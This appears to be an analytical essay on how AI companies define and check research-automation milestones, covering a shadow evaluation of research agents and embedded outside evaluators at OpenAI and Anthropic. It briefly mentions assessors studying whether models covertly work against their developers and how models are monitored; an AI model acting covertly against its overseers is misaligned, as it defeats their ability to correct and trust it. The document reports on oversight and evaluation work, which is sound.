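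Anthropic has less reason to avoid crossing its research threshold than it once did. According to GovAI, the company originally committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. Its 2026 policy separates what Anthropic will do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. If Anthropic crosses the threshold, it must delay its work mainly when it has a clear lead over competitors, or when those competitors have all made a strong case that their own models are safe. It could therefore cross the threshold and continue if it were in a close race with less careful rivals.

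Anthropic's announcement in September that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI R&D is consistent with its conclusion that Claude has not reached its research automation threshold. Claude can do most of the work on a quarter of the tasks without being able to replace the whole staff, and progress may not double if people still do the slowest parts. OpenAI's "research intern" milestone and its High level also measure different things. The companies can therefore announce a milestone and say they have not reached a threshold in the same month, but they chose both definitions and have revised the wording of both as the evidence came in.

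## How the definitions compare on independence and whether outsiders could check them

A research system's independence depends on which parts of the work people keep for themselves. OpenAI's two goals and Anthropic's definition of powerful AI divide the work differently. Google DeepMind has no dated research goal. Its closest equivalent is the automation level in its safety policy, which a model reaches if it could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI. OpenAI's wording is from September 2026. "Unstated" marks what a definition leaves out.

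| Question | Research intern | Automated AI researcher | Powerful AI | Google DeepMind's automation level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the problem? | People | Unstated | People can assign it; unstated whether they must | Unstated |
| Who designs the work? | Unstated | Unstated | The system | The system |
| Who runs the work? | The system, under human direction | The system, under human supervision | The system | The system |
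| Who judges the result? | Unstated, though OpenAI says that people currently do | Unstated | Unstated | The system, so far as this is the team's job |
| How long does it work alone? | Unstated; some tasks would take a skilled researcher a few days | Unstated | Hours, days or weeks | Unstated |
| Which fields? | Unstated | Deep learning and alignment | Most fields | AI development |

The definitions are clearest about who runs the work and mostly vague about who judges it, although judging can take a lot of skilled labour. In Google DeepMind's Erdős trial, people had to grade 200 answers to find 13 that correctly answered the intended question. A system that wrote a hundred papers could meet either of OpenAI's definitions even if OpenAI's staff had to find the one worth publishing.

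Google DeepMind's automation level requires the most independence within AI research. A research team decides which experiments to run and whether they worked, so a system that needed a person to do either wouldn't qualify. "Powerful AI" has to cover far more fields than AI research.

OpenAI has specified less about its more ambitious system, the automated AI researcher, than about its intern. It gives a type of task for the intern and a length for some of those tasks. It has given neither for the automated AI researcher since it dropped "larger research projects" from the description.

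### Which milestones an outsider could check

None of the four comes with a full set of resolution criteria:

| Criterion | Research intern | Automated AI researcher | Powerful AI | Google DeepMind's automation level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | September 2026 | March 2028 | Late 2026 or early 2027 | None |
| System | Unnamed | Unnamed | Any developer's | The Google model under assessment |
| Task set | "Well-defined" research tasks, with no list | None | None | All the work of a Google team |
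| Success rate | None | None | None | None |
| Interventions allowed | Direction, with no limit | Supervision, with no limit | Answers to the system's questions | Unstated |
| Judge | Unnamed; OpenAI in practice | Unnamed | Unnamed | Google |
| Condition for a miss | None | None | None | None, because Google made no forecast |
| **Verdict** | Checkable only with company data | Not checkable as worded | Not checkable as worded | Checkable only with company data |

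OpenAI could use its own records of the multi-day tasks its staff delegated to determine whether it has a research intern. Outsiders could support its claim to have one but couldn't disprove it. If a university researcher gave GPT-6 Astra ten well-defined three-day tasks and it finished a few under her direction, that would largely confirm the claim. If it failed all ten, the claim could still be true, because OpenAI never said that Astra was the intern.

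The definition of an automated AI researcher is harder for outsiders to check, because OpenAI's existing agents arguably fit it already. They work under human supervision, and OpenAI reports that many of its staff think the agents are speeding up research. OpenAI must have something much more capable in mind, since it set the goal for March 2028, but it hasn't said how much more capable, so no result on that date would clearly count as a failure.

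Powerful AI gets the same rating because no exam could show exactly when an AI reaches the level of a Nobel Prize winner. It would move up to "checkable only with company data" under Greenblatt's restatement of the forecast, because AI company employees could judge whether AI was doing AI research by itself.

Google's automation level has the clearest set of tasks. The company could give a system one team's work for three months and compare the results, because it knows what each team does and costs, but outsiders don't have that information.

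Outsiders can already check one of Google DeepMind's smaller claims, about how much AI contributed to the eigenweights result, because the prompts and raw outputs are public. But that claim concerns only one finished piece of mathematics.

### A test on unpublished research questions

Outsiders don't need permission to test the models that companies sell. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test on research that has no answer key.

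They thought the two usual methods, automatically scored tests and blind peer review, were inadequate. Automatic scoring works only when success can be reduced to a number. Peer review can assess open-ended work but is unreliable. When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and mention only the accepted ones.

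Their alternative, which they call a shadow evaluation, gives an agent the central question of a good paper that isn't public yet. The paper's authors then grade the agent's attempt as they would a conference submission. The agent can't look up the findings, and the graders have spent months on the same problem.

Kirgis and colleagues used two NeurIPS submissions. One was about the structure of the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was about detecting when a model that makes predictions from tables is working with data unlike its training data. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each, with $3,000 of model use, additional money for processors, and a computer with full web access. They gave it no hints about promising approaches.

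They rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired rented processors that kept crashing. Nine of the 11 study collaborators who answered the question had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

The agents also started with sensible ideas, similar to those the authors first tried, but abandoned them after small experiments on synthetic or hand-picked data. On the personas question, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on one method after five. On the other question, the agent tried a few signals that didn't work and concluded that no useful signal existed, which the grader called "a huge leap".

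Each agent could send its drafts to an AI reviewer that it ran itself. Over about fifteen rounds, that reviewer never recommended acceptance and raised many of the objections the human experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

The study is good evidence about two attempts but weaker evidence about AI research in general. The graders knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches. Some of the study's leaders disclose that they were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is close. The team also intervened to fix a software bug, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing, though none of this supplied research ideas. When the team repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol, the model used up its budget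 in just over two days and made most of the same mistakes.

The tests couldn't include Anthropic's stronger Fable 5 because Anthropic had deliberately limited the model's abilities in frontier AI research. Developers have released better models since, so the scores may be out of date.

The rejections don't count against OpenAI's research intern, because the questions were open-ended and nobody directed the agents. But they suggest that the agents available in mid-2026 were far from working as automated AI researchers. The experiment could test for an intern if the original authors directed the agent for an hour a day. If the grade then rose from "reject" to "accept", that would show that the agent had mostly lacked the judgement that an hour of direction can supply.

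### What METR could learn inside Anthropic

METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic shows what an outsider can learn with company data. The estimate that progress had doubled rested on benchmark results, research staff records, surveys and interviews with roughly 15 employees. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models.

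The assessment also covered independence. According to Infobae, people told METR that research at Anthropic was advancing mainly with AI's help rather than through fully autonomous contributions by AI. This testimony is useful but much less precise than a count of tasks and interventions would be.

METR had access to a private version of Anthropic's Risk Report, which allowed it to disagree with the company. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold. Readers can't fully check METR's reasoning because of Anthropic's redactions. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted this drawback in comments published by ETV Bharat, arguing that revealing what was driving the speed-up could help other developers go faster, which would increase the risks METR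 was worried about.

### Embedded evaluators since September 2026

McCandlish also said that METR's work was separate from the embedded evaluators his company had promised. Amodei made that promise on 12 September 2026, and Altman made a similar one for OpenAI the same day, offering "employee-like access". According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later.

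The companies then negotiated for more control than this. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as recently as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. By 8 October, Anthropic had apparently changed its position in talks with some evaluators. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text.

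Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work and that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic was also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money.

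In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they had lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this.

On 16 November the company named its first four assessors in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what they will study:

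- Apollo Research: whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- Goodfire: the inner workings of models during training, to find faults and improve alignment.
- METR: alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce: what OpenAI's own alignment tests miss.

These questions don't include whether OpenAI's agents can do research on their own, and nobody has the job of finding out whether the company had a research intern in September. The assessors might still come across relevant evidence, since OpenAI says they can receive source code, training data and unreleased versions of models when an evaluation needs them.

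The terms would also make that job difficult. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Anthropic used such messages for its R&D Automation Index, so an assessor without them would struggle to build a similar index for OpenAI.

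Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month stay at OpenAI by a six-person team. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance approaches the team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo has the right to explain publicly what limits it worked under, which would at least let readers see how much the team could check. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay.

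Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) cites a footnote in which OpenAI conceded that METR's study would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed. The magazine isn't a neutral critic, since its parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the concession is OpenAI's own. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the programme didn't fulfil Altman's pledge. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. That doesn't adequately answer the criticism, because Altman had promised more than a pilot.

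Even full access might not be enough, because agents produce far more material than people can read. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of their analysis to AI agents. Greenblatt, who took part, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong or overconfident, or left out key details. An evaluator who checks research automation this way has to trust the same kind of system they are evaluating.

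### Grading a forecast by its pace

In early 2026, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, graded its own predictions for 2025. It estimated how quickly each predicted quantity had changed compared with the scenario, instead of simply marking predictions right or wrong. A score of 1 meant progress was on schedule, and 0.5 meant it was half as fast.

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* estimates from its combined scores that real progress ran at 58% to 66% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. It includes a public spreadsheet of the quantitative predictions and their outcomes, so readers can dispute individual grades. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the scenario's pace, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the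 group moved the dates to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

The AI Futures Project graded its own forecast, using a method that depends heavily on the starting point. It later explained that it had overestimated how much AI was helping people in early 2025, because METR had not yet published a study suggesting that AI tools slowed developers down. By late 2025, the help had grown to about the level the group had assumed for early 2025. The grading counted this growth as no progress, so the grade was arguably too harsh.

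A survey avoids some of these problems because readers can compare many people's answers to the same questions, and no single group picks the questions that suit its own view. The AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked people to forecast AI developments in 2025 and analysed the answers with the AI Futures Project and Epoch AI.

OpenAI couldn't have graded its intern goal by the pace of progress, because it published no starting value or expected path. If Pachocki had said in October 2025 that agents could finish 5% of three-day research tasks and would reach 50% by September 2026, a result of 30% would have been a miss, but everyone could have seen how far behind schedule the work was.

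### The case for loose definitions

OpenAI's goal was vague, but the public still learned more from it than if the company had said nothing. OpenAI set a date of September 2026, which gave critics a reason to examine what its agents could do that month. When it declared success, it published what Fortune called an "unusually granular" picture of automation inside the company.

Greenblatt doubted Anthropic's forecast but wrote for Redwood Research that the company deserved some credit for making predictions at all. He knew of no other AI company with an official timeline for AGI. If critics punish only the companies that publish dates, the others will learn not to publish any.

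A precise definition can also measure the wrong thing. Agents have already beaten human experts at narrow, automatically scored research tasks, such as optimising small language models. A developer that had chosen such a task as its milestone could have announced an automated researcher while the agents in the shadow evaluations were failing to get a paper accepted. METR similarly worries that Anthropic's benchmark index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to verify. Making a test a public goal also gives a company's staff a reason to train models for it.

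Tests also don't necessarily predict how a system will behave elsewhere. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research calls it "very difficult" to learn much from an evaluation beyond the specific settings it covers. Benchmarks can also become outdated, so one that looked hard in October 2025 might have been useless by September 2026. Kinniment and colleagues warn that the abilities most relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure.

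These are good reasons not to make a single benchmark the milestone, but they don't justify leaving out a success rate, a limit on human help or what would count as missing the forecast. A developer can specify all three without narrowing the research that the system has to do.

### A research intern goal that could fail

OpenAI could have kept its own definition and made it checkable:

> By 30 September 2026, OpenAI will name one system as its research intern. An outside evaluator will draw 30 tasks at random from the well-defined research tasks that OpenAI's staff have planned but not started. Before the draw, staff must have estimated that each task would take a skilled researcher two to five days. The system gets one attempt at each task, and a researcher may direct it for up to a tenth of the estimated time. A second researcher, whom the evaluator chooses, accepts the result only if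 the team can use it without redoing any part. OpenAI meets the goal if the second researchers accept at least 18 results and the evaluator publishes the count by 31 October.

This version keeps the well-defined tasks, the human direction and the task length of a few days. Unlike a test of full autonomy, it allows people to help, but somebody has to record how long they spend helping. On a task of 24 working hours, the researcher could spend up to 2 hours 24 minutes directing the system.

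Thirty tasks would usually be enough to tell a good intern from an unreliable one. A system that could complete half of all such tasks would have about an 18% chance of completing at least 18 of the 30 drawn, while one that could complete 70% would have about a 92% chance.

The test would also be hard to pass without doing useful research. Its tasks are jobs OpenAI wants done, so training a system for the test would mostly make it a better intern. Passing wouldn't show that AI had automated research as a whole, but OpenAI never claimed that for the intern. The evaluator would publish the count without describing the tasks, which should reduce the conflict over trade secrets that led to so many redactions at Anthropic.

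Staff could still fill the list with easy tasks or overestimate how long they would take. The evaluator could discourage this by also giving a few of the tasks to people and publishing how long they took. OpenAI already records interventions and classifies whether its agents succeed, so it would mainly need to have an outsider draw the tasks and to record how long its researchers spent helping.
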